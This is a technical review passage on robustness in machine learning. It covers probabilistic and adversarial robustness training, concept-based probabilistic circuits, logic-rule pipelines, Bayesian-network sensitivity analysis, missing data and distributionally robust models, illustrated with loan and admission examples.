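Smoothing protects against every change up to a certain length. If disturbances are random, it may be enough to withstand most of them, and Robey and colleagues train networks for this purpose. They choose a tolerance ρ and count an input x with label y as a failure only if random noise δ makes the network h wrong with probability above ρ. The aim is to minimise the share of failures:

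minimise Pr over inputs [ Pr over noise (h(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ ]

Under the bank's random data-entry errors, the approval of (1,1,1) flips with probability 0.109 and that of (1,1,0) with probability 0.181. Only the second counts as a failure at ρ = 0.15, but both do at ρ = 0.05.

This share is hard to minimise directly because small adjustments to a network usually leave it unchanged. Training therefore uses a loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. Robey and colleagues borrow two measures of tail risk from finance. The value at risk is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share ρ of losses. CVaR is never lower than the value at risk, so reducing it also limits the value at risk, and it is easier to compute:

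CVaR = minimum over α of [α + average of max(loss − α, 0) / ρ]

Suppose that, of ten noisy copies of an image, eight have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.48 and the maximum is 3. For ρ = 0.2, the value at risk is 0.1 and the CVaR is 2, the average of the two worst losses. Training with ordinary random noise would reduce the average, adversarial training would target the maximum, and Robey and colleagues' method reduces the CVaR. As ρ rises to 1, CVaR becomes the average, and as ρ approaches 0, it approaches the maximum.

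For each training image, the program draws several random disturbances, adjusts α in a few small steps and then changes the network to reduce the losses above α.

In theory, this relaxation can remove most of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Robey and colleagues study two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with random disturbances of length up to ε. For any fixed ρ above 0 and up to one half, the best robust linear classifier has an error only about 1/√d above the lowest possible ordinary error, whereas for worst-case robustness the gap does not vanish as d grows. The gap shrinks in the relaxed case because a random disturbance in high dimensions rarely points towards the decision boundary. With 784 dimensions, 99% of such disturbances move an input less than about 0.08ε in that direction, while an attacker can use the full ε.

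They tested the method on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. PGD and DALE are two versions of adversarial training.

| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Correct under at least 99% of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial, DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
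| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The new method did best under random noise and lost almost no accuracy on clean images, but it gave no protection against an attacker.

### Is adversarial training good enough for random noise?

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets. They found that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it, and also protects against attacks.

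Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Robey and colleagues' measure includes all test images, so images that the network misclassifies even without noise lower its score. Zhang and colleagues consider this an inconsistency in the evaluation code and count only the images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Dividing the last column of the table above by the first gives a rough idea of the effect. PGD then scores 97.6% and Robey and colleagues' method 94.4%, which reverses their order.

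Both measures are reasonable. Zhang and colleagues' version isolates stability, but a user also cares about how often the network is right. Multiplying their score by the accuracy on clean images gives the share of all images that are both correct and stable. The table does this for CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 0.03, where "stable" means that the answer survives at least 99% of the noise:

| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under a strong attack | Stable, among correct images | Correct and stable, among all images | Seconds per training round |
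|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.8% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.6% | 47.1% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 47.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 160 |

KL-PGD is a new variant of PGD that searches for the disturbances that most change the network's output probabilities. AT-PR adapts adversarial training to random noise by searching for the disturbance surrounded by the largest region of errors.

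Adding random noise during training gives the largest share of images that are classified correctly and stably, and it is as fast as ordinary training. However, this advantage holds only if the noise stays at the level used in training. When the noise is four times as strong, images that were initially classified correctly remain so with an average probability of 70%, compared with 95% for PGD.

CVaR did worse here than in Robey and colleagues' experiments. It lost five points of accuracy on clean images, compared with less than one in theirs. It also took twice as long per round as PGD, although they present it as requiring less computation than adversarial training. The results seem to depend heavily on the settings.

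Another weakness of adversarial training is that its robustness carries over less well to new images. With PGD, the average probability of withstanding noise was 11.4 points higher on training images than on new ones, compared with 3.9 points for CVaR. Zhang and colleagues still suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to handle random noise. That seems right if attacks or unexpectedly strong noise are possible, but training with random noise did better in their own experiments when the noise was mild and well understood.

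### A bound that leads back to random noise

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They express it through the divergence between the noise distribution and a second distribution that favours inputs with high losses. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / (lowest loss of any misclassified input)

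The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the network misclassifies an input, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 over noisy copies therefore guarantees that the network classifies at least about 90% of them correctly.

Raising this bound mainly means reducing the average loss under noise, which training with random noise already does. The method looks more like adversarial training. It searches for disturbances with high losses, but gives each one a weight of e^(−β × loss) so that extreme cases count less. In the exact version, which uses many disturbances per image, the weights cancel the effect of the search, and the result is the average over plain noise. The practical version uses one disturbance per image and a very small β, such as 0.001, so the weights have little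 effect. At that β, a disturbance with a loss of 5 gets 99.6% of the weight of one with a loss of 1.

Across two datasets and two network designs, the method had the highest probabilistic robustness of those tested. Its lead over the next best method was only 0.1 to 0.3 points at a noise level of 0.1, and 0.3 to 3.5 points at 0.2. The tradeoff was much weaker protection against attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, accuracy under attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training.

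Removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness at the 0.2 level from 67.1% to 64.0% in one test and made no difference in another. If β was really as small as 0.001, the weights seem unlikely to account for a three-point gain. The results so far give little reason to prefer this method to ordinary adversarial training.

### Recognising concepts first

Another approach changes the structure of the classifier. Concept bottleneck models first recognise concepts that people understand, such as colour and shape, and then derive the class from those concepts. This makes a decision easier to explain, but usually at some cost in accuracy compared with an ordinary deep network. Neural probabilistic circuits aim to reduce that cost by using a probabilistic circuit for the second step. A neural network estimates the probability of each concept value aₖ in an image x, and the circuit supplies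 the probability of each class y for every combination a of values:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x) × P(y | a)

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) proved that the circuit does not make such a classifier more vulnerable. They measured the effect of an attack by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If the concepts are independent given the image, an attack changes the class probabilities by no more than the sum of its effects on the individual concepts. For example, if an attack changes the probabilities for colour by 0.10 and those for shape and symbol by 0.02 each, the class probabilities change by at most 0.14. This holds for any circuit, because averaging over fixed class probabilities can't enlarge a difference.

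But a large change to one concept can still flip the decision. Chen and Zhao give the example of a no-entry sign whose concepts are red, circle and slash. If an attacker makes the network predict blue instead of red, most of the probability moves to the combination of blue, circle and slash. The circuit may assign a very low probability to a no-entry sign given that combination, even though two of the three concepts still match that sign.

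Their improved classifier, RNPC, uses the same network and circuit but combines them differently:

1. It lists the concept combinations that are common in the training data and groups them by their most likely class.
2. It finds the smallest number of concepts, d, that separates a common combination of one class from a common combination of another. The radius r is (d − 1)/2, rounded down.
3. It gives each class a neighbourhood, which contains the class's common combinations and any uncommon ones that differ from them in at most r concepts.
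4. It adds up the probability of each neighbourhood and multiplies this by the circuit's answers for the common combinations only.

The score for class y is then

Σ_c P(concepts in neighbourhood of c | x) × Σ_{a common in c} P(y | a)

and dividing by the total over all classes turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose there is only one other sign, with the concepts blue, square and arrow. The two signs differ in all three concepts, so d = 3 and r = 1. Before the attack, the network gives each correct concept a probability of 0.95. The attack reduces the probability of red to 0.10.

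| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Red, circle, slash | 0.857 | 0.090 |
| Blue, circle, slash | 0.045 | 0.812 |
| Whole no-entry neighbourhood | 0.993 | 0.912 |

The probability of the correct combination falls sharply, but most of the probability stays in the same neighbourhood, so RNPC still recognises a no-entry sign. RNPC is also faster because it queries the circuit for fewer combinations.

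### How strong are the guarantees for RNPC?

Chen and Zhao prove that the change in RNPC's class probabilities is at most the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's probability. This bound can be very loose. In the example, the probability of the other sign's neighbourhood rises from 0.007 to 0.088, which makes the bound about 11. No probability can change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative here, even though the decision stays the same.

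Another theorem compares the two classifiers. It assumes that the concepts are independent given the image and that the network is randomised and satisfies ε-differential privacy, which here means that no permitted change to the image multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε. With K concepts, the bound for RNPC is α = e^(Kε) − 1. The bound for the original classifier is α times half the number of concept combinations, or 50,000α for five digits. Both bounds are exact in some cases. However, an ordinary network may not satisfy the privacy condition, and a higher upper bound doesn't prove that a particular classifier is less robust.

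Pooling also discards information, so an ideal RNPC may not give the true class probabilities, even if the concepts contain everything about the image that matters for the class and are independent given the image. An ideal neural probabilistic circuit gives them under these conditions.

In the experiments, this made almost no difference on clean images. For two of the datasets, the task is to add three or five handwritten digits, and the others contain faces and traffic signs.

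| Dataset | Standard concept bottleneck model | Neural probabilistic circuit | RNPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 99.02% | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| Five digits | 99.37% | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| Faces | 99.83% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Traffic signs | 99.42% | 99.57% | 99.49% |

RNPC stayed above 80% accuracy under the strongest attack on a single digit in the five-digit task, while the original circuit fell below 40%. RNPC's advantage shrank once an attack targeted more concepts than the radius allows for. Both versions were very robust on faces.

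On traffic signs, RNPC was no better than the original. The network had apparently learned to use one concept as evidence for another, because diamond-shaped signs in the data are always white. An attack on one concept therefore damaged several, which is more than the radius of 1 can tolerate. Adversarial training of the network reduced this problem and made both versions more robust.

These datasets suit the method unusually well, because Chen and Zhao allowed only certain combinations of concepts so that the classes would differ in at least three of them. In an unrestricted addition task, changing one digit changes the sum, so d would be 1 and the radius 0. The same is true of the bank, where applicants (1,1,0) and (0,1,0) differ only in income but get different decisions. Many classification problems lack the redundant concepts that RNPC needs.

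### Adding logical rules

Redundancy can also come from knowledge about how classes are related. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) train several networks, called sensors, and connect them with a Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted logical rules. A combination of answers is less probable if it breaks a rule.

In their simplest example, one sensor detects cats, another detects animals, and the rule is that every cat is an animal. Suppose the image contains neither, but an attacker raises the first sensor's probability of a cat to 0.6, while the second still gives a probability of 0.1 for an animal. If the rule is absolute, it excludes "cat but not animal", which would otherwise have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Of the remaining 0.46, only 0.06 belongs to "cat and animal", so the probability of a cat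 falls to 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13. To get it above one half, the attacker would also have to raise the animal probability above two thirds.

Certifying such a system requires bounds on both parts. Randomized smoothing limits how much an attack can change each sensor's probability. Bounding the resulting change in the final answer is harder. Yang and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as computing the answer's probability, which is #P-hard for Markov logic networks.

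The proof multiplies the odds of "yes" by an adjustable factor e^β. The resulting probability changes fastest with β when it equals one half. Someone with a fast robustness test could therefore find the β at which this happens and use it to calculate the original odds. If β is 1.1 at that point, the original odds are e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33 and the original probability is 0.25.

Yang and colleagues avoid the hardest cases by using rules whose exact probabilities are still feasible to compute. The final probability is the total weight of the "yes" cases divided by the total weight of all cases. They bound the numerator and denominator separately and add adjustable terms to keep the result from becoming too loose. For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, they can calculate the exact range efficiently.

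They tested the system on photographs of 18 kinds of primate, with 25 sensors for the species and for groups such as apes and monkeys. The rules state which groups contain which species and which classes exclude each other. The table gives the certified accuracy for smoothing noise of σ = 0.25:

| Length of the attack | Sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
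| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The rules also raised accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% when there was no attack. They help most when few sensors are under attack, because the other sensors' outputs can then outweigh theirs. But if all the sensors use the same photograph, changing its pixels affects all of them. The results for 10% are therefore realistic only if the sensors have separate inputs, such as images from different cameras. The rules also can't distinguish a gorilla from a chimpanzee if the attack fools the gorilla sensor completely, because both are great apes.

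A second experiment extracted share prices from news articles, using rules such as one requiring a reported rise to match the two prices. When the attack lowered every sensor's confidence by 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with rules and 94.7% without. At 0.9, it was 58.8% with rules and 38.4% without. Some of these figures are puzzling, because certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same test, yet the reported accuracy without rules was 91.3% with no attack and 99.7% under a weak one.

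Computing exact probabilities limits the number of rules. *CARE* (2022) instead approximates the probabilities with a neural network, which allowed the approach to handle larger image datasets and detect malware in PDF files. It had higher certified robustness than the earlier defences in its comparison.

### Making explanations tractable

Concepts and rules make a decision easier to follow, but the networks that recognise the concepts remain black boxes. To explain the whole decision exactly, one can choose a classifier that allows it, such as a single decision tree or a points system with small whole-number weights.

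Few experiments directly measure how much this reduces accuracy. Rounding the weights made little difference to the digit and naive Bayes classifiers described earlier, but those are small models. The results don't show how much accuracy a bank or hospital would lose by giving up a large network or forest.

The other option is to keep the classifier and learn the explanation. In *Learning Interpretable Circuits*, a thesis from the CRIL laboratory at Artois University, Nguyen Duong (2025) treats a probabilistic explanation as a very small model learned from examples of the classifier's behaviour. For a classifier, this model is a monotone monomial, a list of conditions joined by AND, with no negations. For applicant (1,1,1), "Income" and "Income AND LowDebt" are two candidates. A constraint solver searches for the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples. For models that output numbers,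 the explanation has the same weighted form that Koriche and colleagues use.

The thesis gives approximation guarantees for this approach and reports that its explanations are more faithful and interpretable than those of Anchors, LIME and MAPLE. The approach leaves the classifier unchanged, so no accuracy is lost, but an explanation can be wrong for some of the inputs it covers, as Koriche and colleagues' tests showed. A bank that has to give exact reasons for every refusal would do better to test whether a small decision tree is accurate enough.

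## What if the assumed distribution is wrong?

A small decision tree lets a bank compute the same-decision probability (SDP) exactly, but an exact calculation with the wrong feature distribution still gives the wrong answer. Suppose the bank knows only that between 60% and 90% of applicants with a steady income have low debt, and that half have a long history whatever their debt. If q is the true share with low debt, the SDP of an approval based on income alone is

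1 − 0.5 × (1 − q)

This is 0.80 for q = 0.6 and 0.95 for q = 0.9. The earlier figure of 0.85 is too high if q is below 0.7, so the bank can safely promise only 0.80.

Feature attributions have the same problem. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the single distribution with a region of possible ones and looks for each feature's lowest and highest score. If the bank's features are independent and the share with low debt is between 0.6 and 0.9, the score of Income for applicant (1,1,1) stays between 0.373 and 0.393, while the score of LowDebt can vary fourfold, from 0.018 to 0.073.

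### One uncertain probability

Sensitivity analysis examines how a model's output changes with its parameters. In a Bayesian network, the probability of a complete assignment is a product of table entries. Let x be one uncertain entry, and suppose the other entries in its row rescale so that the row still adds up to 1. Each product is then a constant, a constant times x, or a constant times 1 − x. Any sum of such products is linear in x, and a posterior probability is one sum divided by another:

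Pr(class | evidence) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

For the university applicant from the first section, who failed the entrance exam, x could be the probability that an admitted student failed it. That probability was 0.60. The applicant's probability of admission is 0.0838x / (0.0838x + 0.00524). With a threshold of T = 0.5, the decision to admit holds whenever x is above about 0.06, so a modest error in x doesn't change it. With T = 0.9, it holds only when x is above about 0.56, which is close enough to the estimate that a small error could reverse the decision.

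The same calculation works for any entry in a network once its four constants are known. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, obtain the constants for all entries with three passes through a junction tree, which groups the network's variables into overlapping clusters. Earlier methods needed several passes for each entry.

Charitos and van der Gaag (2006), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks*, apply this to pneumonia in intensive-care patients on ventilators. In their example, a doctor withholds treatment if the probability of pneumonia is below 0.12, starts it if the probability is above 0.64, and orders more tests in between. One patient's probability on the fourth day is 0.134, so the doctor orders tests. The network assumes that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a raised white blood cell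 count. If the true figure were below 67.6%, the doctor would withhold treatment instead. Their network uses the same tables every day, so x can appear several times in a product and the linear functions become higher-degree polynomials. A decision may then hold for several separate ranges of x.

Errors in small probabilities often matter most. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2002) consider a report that people are fleeing a building where there is no smoke. Their network gives a 50% chance that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. Raising the assumed rate of tampering from 2% to 3.6% increases this to 65%. The change multiplies the assumed odds of tampering by about 1.85, and the odds of the conclusion rise by the same factor. Chan and Darwiche prove that changing one yes/no probability never changes the odds of any conclusion by a larger factor than it changes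 that probability's own odds. By this measure, an error of 1.6 percentage points is much more serious for a probability near zero than for one near one half.

Wright and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness*, object to ratio-based measures because they depend heavily on small probabilities, which experts estimate badly and data rarely determine. They prefer total variation distance, which directly limits the error in any event's probability, and therefore in the SDP. If the assumed distribution of the unknown features is within 0.05 of the true one in total variation distance, and the SDP computed from it is 0.85, the true SDP is at least 0.80.

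### Many errors at once

Varying one probability at a time can miss a weakness. In a version of the fire example with smoke, the probability of tampering is 2.87%. Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, ask what would lower it to 1%. No change to a single entry in the alarm's table can do this, but changing several of its entries can. Analysing a whole table takes little more work than analysing one entry, but the time this kind of method takes grows exponentially with the number of tables that can change together.

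De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (2014), give a method for varying all the tables at once to check whether the most probable answer stays the same, rather than how much its probability changes. In their example, A is true with probability 0.45. B is true with probability 0.2 if A is true and 0.9 if A is false. The most probable combination is "B but not A", at 0.495, followed by "A but not B", at 0.36. If each of the three numbers can be wrong by up to 0.06, this order can reverse only if all three are wrong. "A but not B" can then have probability 0.51 × 0.86 = 0.439, while "B but not A" has 0.49 × 0.84 = 0.412.

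Their algorithm finds the smallest error level ε that can overturn the answer:

1. For each table, compute the largest permitted ratio between the entry that supports a rival answer and the entry that supports the current one.
2. Multiply these ratios to get the rival's best case. Here the product is (0.45 + ε) / (0.55 − ε) × (0.8 + ε) / (0.9 − ε).
3. Find the rival with the highest product. The program does this by forbidding the current value of each variable in turn and searching for the most probable answer that remains, with the ratios in place of the original tables.
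4. If the highest product is below 1, the answer is robust at this ε. Try larger and smaller values until the limit is clear.

In the example, the product reaches 1 at ε = 0.05. With n variables, each test takes at most about n times as long as one ordinary search for the most probable answer. That search is NP-hard in general but quick for simple networks such as naive Bayes.

For Bayesian networks, De Bock and colleagues use ε-contamination, which replaces a share ε of each distribution in the tables with any other distribution. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, give a simple formula for naive Bayes. The university's decision to admit its applicant can fail once

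(0.7 + t)(0.10 + t)(0.11 + t)(0.80 + t)(0.85 + t) = 0.0503, where t = ε / (1 − ε)

The left side starts from the probabilities for rejected students, and the right side is the joint probability of admission and this profile. The solution is ε ≈ 0.127, so the decision stays the same even if about an eighth of every distribution is wrong in the worst possible way. If the contamination applies to the joint distribution as a whole, the limit is only 0.043, because all of the contamination can fall on rejected students with exactly this profile.

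### Are robust decisions more often correct?

De Bock and colleagues tested whether this limit, ε*, helps identify wrong answers. One model predicted which of 23 facial muscle movements were present in photographs of posed expressions. The median ε* fell steadily as the number of wrong predictions per face rose from zero to four. They also trained naive Bayes classifiers on 18 public datasets, and accuracy was clearly higher for decisions with a higher ε*. They call the correlation strong but give only plots, not a coefficient.

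Detavernier and De Bock (2026) ran a more recent test in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*. A generative forest is a random forest extended into a probabilistic circuit that also models the features. To compare robustness with several measures of uncertainty, they discarded each classifier's least trustworthy decisions and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over 11 datasets. One uncertainty measure was entropy, which is high when the classifier gives several classes similar probabilities. Another was disagreement between copies of the classifier trained on resampled data.

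| Classifier | Measure of trust | 10% discarded | 25% discarded | 75% discarded | 90% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Robustness (ε-contamination) | 82.1% | 85.1% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Naive Bayes | Entropy | 82.3% | 85.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| Naive Bayes | Disagreement | 81.9% | 84.7% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Generative forest | Robustness (ε-contamination) | 83.8% | 86.2% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
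| Generative forest | Entropy | 83.8% | 85.3% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Generative forest | Disagreement | 83.7% | 85.7% | 89.9% | 91.7% |

For naive Bayes, the measures are almost equally good. For forests, entropy fails badly when only the most trusted decisions remain, so the forest is often wrong when it is most confident. Robustness avoids this problem without retraining. Neither robustness nor disagreement is clearly better in the results, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to choose between them.

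Robustness may be most useful when the training data are scarce or come from a different population. In the 2025 experiments with artificial data, it kept working well in these conditions while uncertainty measures got worse. Detavernier and De Bock, in *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), found that combining the two approaches worked better than using either alone.

Robustness doesn't always add information, though. De Bock's (2025) slide presentation *Robustness Quantification* includes a robustness measure for classifiers with continuous features. It equals the probability of the top class divided by that of the runner-up. With two classes, this measure ranks decisions exactly as their posterior probabilities do.

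### Values that are missing for a reason

Even a perfect model of the applicants can give the bank the wrong SDP if values are not missing at random. Suppose 70% of applicants with an income have low debt, and the debt question is left blank by 10% of those with low debt and 60% of those with high debt. Among the applicants who leave it blank, the probability of low debt is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28. If credit history is also unknown, the SDP of an approval based on income is 0.64, not the 0.85 the bank would get by using the original 70%.

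The recorded data alone can't show whether this is happening. Villanueva Llerena, Mauá and Antonucci, in *Cautious Classification with Data Missing Not at Random using Generative Random Forests* (2021), therefore check whether a classification survives every way of filling in the gaps. For classes y′ and y″, known features o and possible completions u, they compute

minimum over u of [Pr(y′, o, u) − Pr(y″, o, u)]

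If the result is positive, y′ is more probable than y″ whatever the missing values are. If neither class is more probable for all missing values, the classifier returns both. With two classes and a threshold of one half, and if every completion is possible, a decision passes this test only if its SDP is 1.

Checking every completion separately would take exponential time, and the problem is coNP-complete even for smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuits. A linear-time algorithm exists for circuits that are also tree-shaped and keep the class separate from the choice between branches. A single decision tree with a simple feature model in each leaf has this form.

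Suppose a tree predicts whether applicants will repay. The 70% with low debt repay with probability 0.9, and the 30% with high debt repay with probability 0.4. If debt is unknown, averaging gives a reassuring 0.75. The algorithm instead computes the lead of "repay" over "default" in each branch:

- Low debt: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56
- High debt: 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.06

The smaller number is negative, so the prediction isn't robust. In a larger tree, a sum node takes the smallest weighted lead among the branches that fit the known features. A product node multiplies the lead by the probability of the other features, choosing the completion that makes this probability as small as possible if the lead is positive and as large as possible if it is negative. (The published formula has these two cases the wrong way round.)

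The paper's abstract describes the algorithm as exact for generative random forests, but the theorem doesn't cover forests with several trees. A forest averages its trees, so several branches count at once, and the worst completion for one tree may not be the worst for another. The algorithm labels a forest's decision robust only if every tree supports it under every completion. Decisions with this label are robust, but the algorithm can miss others that the forest would also keep under every completion.

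Villanueva Llerena and colleagues tested forests on six datasets after removing values in several ways. Between 29% and 46% of the missing values were missing not at random. The accuracies below are for the ordinary classifier, which averages over the gaps:

| Dataset | Robust decisions | Accuracy on robust decisions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 65.6% | 80.7% | 67.9% |
| DNA | 80.0% | 88.0% | 51.1% |
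| MSNBC | 95.5% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Mushrooms | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Netflix | 53.6% | 77.1% | 65.2% |
| NLTCS | 86.4% | 97.7% | 85.6% |

The test identifies unreliable decisions well on DNA, where the ordinary classifier does little better than a coin toss on the inputs the test flags. On Netflix, the cautious classifier withholds a single answer for nearly half the inputs, although the ordinary classifier would get 65% of those right. If an answer that lists both classes earns half a point, the cautious classifier scores 66.2% on Netflix and the ordinary classifier scores 71.6%. The ordinary classifier scores at least slightly higher on all six datasets.

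Caution helped in another experiment, where classifiers predicted users' ratings from their other ratings and half of the positive ones were hidden. Because the training data also had missing values, the researchers gave the circuit's weights as ranges. For example, if 60 of 100 people take one branch, 20 take the other and 20 have missing values, the first branch's weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Half of the decisions were robust. The ordinary classifier was right on 69.3% of the robust decisions and 45.7% of the others. The cautious classifier's half-point score was 59.7%, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary one.

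### The worst distribution nearby

Another approach is to train the feature model to do well on every distribution near the estimated one. "Near" usually means a small Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. For yes/no features, this distance can be the average number of features that must flip per applicant.

Lowering the share of low debt from 70% to 60% among the bank's applicants with an income requires flipping LowDebt for a tenth of them, or 6% of all applicants. The distance is therefore 0.06, and the SDP falls from 0.85 to 0.80. Another distribution at the same distance lowers the SDP further, to 0.75, because all the flips affect people with a short history and each one turns an approval into a refusal.

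Training against the worst case means solving

maximise over P the minimum over Q of the average of log P(x) for x drawn from Q

where P is the new model and Q is any distribution within distance ε of the original. Computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard even when all features are independent. Ciotinga and Choi (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits*, therefore introduced a circuit version that moves probability only along matching parts of two compatible circuits. It takes time quadratic in the circuits' size and is never smaller than the true distance.

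Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PETER*, use this distance to make an existing circuit more robust without its training data. Their method keeps the original circuit fixed and makes two copies, the new model P and an adversary Q. It then repeats two steps:

1. Draw samples from Q and adjust P to make them more probable.
2. Adjust Q several times to make its samples less probable under P, with a growing penalty if Q moves too far from the original circuit.

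The average of log P under Q is #P-hard to compute for circuits that aren't deterministic, so the second step minimises an upper bound on it. The search may therefore miss the worst distribution.

The researchers compared PETER with the ordinary circuit and with an earlier robust method that trains from scratch on the data, using seven datasets with 16 to 1,000 yes/no features. They left the test inputs clean or flipped one, three or five features, either at random or to make the input as improbable as possible under the ordinary circuit. The table shows the average log-likelihood on the Plants dataset, where higher is better and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. "Level" is the number of flips each robust method was set up to handle.

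| Level | Test inputs | Ordinary circuit | Robust training from scratch | PETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | −14.46 | −21.01 | −14.98 |
| 1 | random flips | −18.78 | −23.65 | −18.03 |
| 1 | adversarial flips | −23.39 | −22.59 | −19.62 |
| 5 | clean | −14.46 | −23.64 | −17.23 |
| 5 | random flips | −32.36 | −32.63 | −27.49 |
| 5 | adversarial flips | −52.40 | −27.54 | −33.30 |

Across all datasets and levels, PETER beat robust training from scratch in 19 of 21 comparisons on clean inputs and 19 of 21 on random flips, although it uses no data. It also beat the ordinary circuit on random flips in 15 of 21 comparisons, though it did worse on clean inputs, usually by a small margin.

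PETER does less well against large adversarial changes. It beat training from scratch on six of the seven datasets with one adversarial flip, on three with three flips and on only one with five. That makes 10 wins out of 21, although the paper reports that PETER won the majority. Ciotinga and colleagues suggest that the circuit distance is the cause. Because it overstates how far apart distributions are, PETER accounts for fewer of them than the stated ε implies. The attacks also targeted the ordinary circuit, so flips chosen to target PETER itself could do more damage.

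These experiments measured only likelihood, and making likelihood robust doesn't necessarily make classifications or explanations robust. Suppose a bank estimates that 30% of its applicants with an income have low debt, with a possible error of 10 percentage points either way. Within that range, 40% gives the best worst-case likelihood because it is closest to one half. If half of these applicants have a long history, a model using 40% gives an SDP of 0.70 for approval, compared with 0.65 under the original estimate. But if the true share is 20%, the SDP is only 0.60. To make a safe claim, the bank would have to look for the distribution with the lowest SDP rather than the lowest likelihood.
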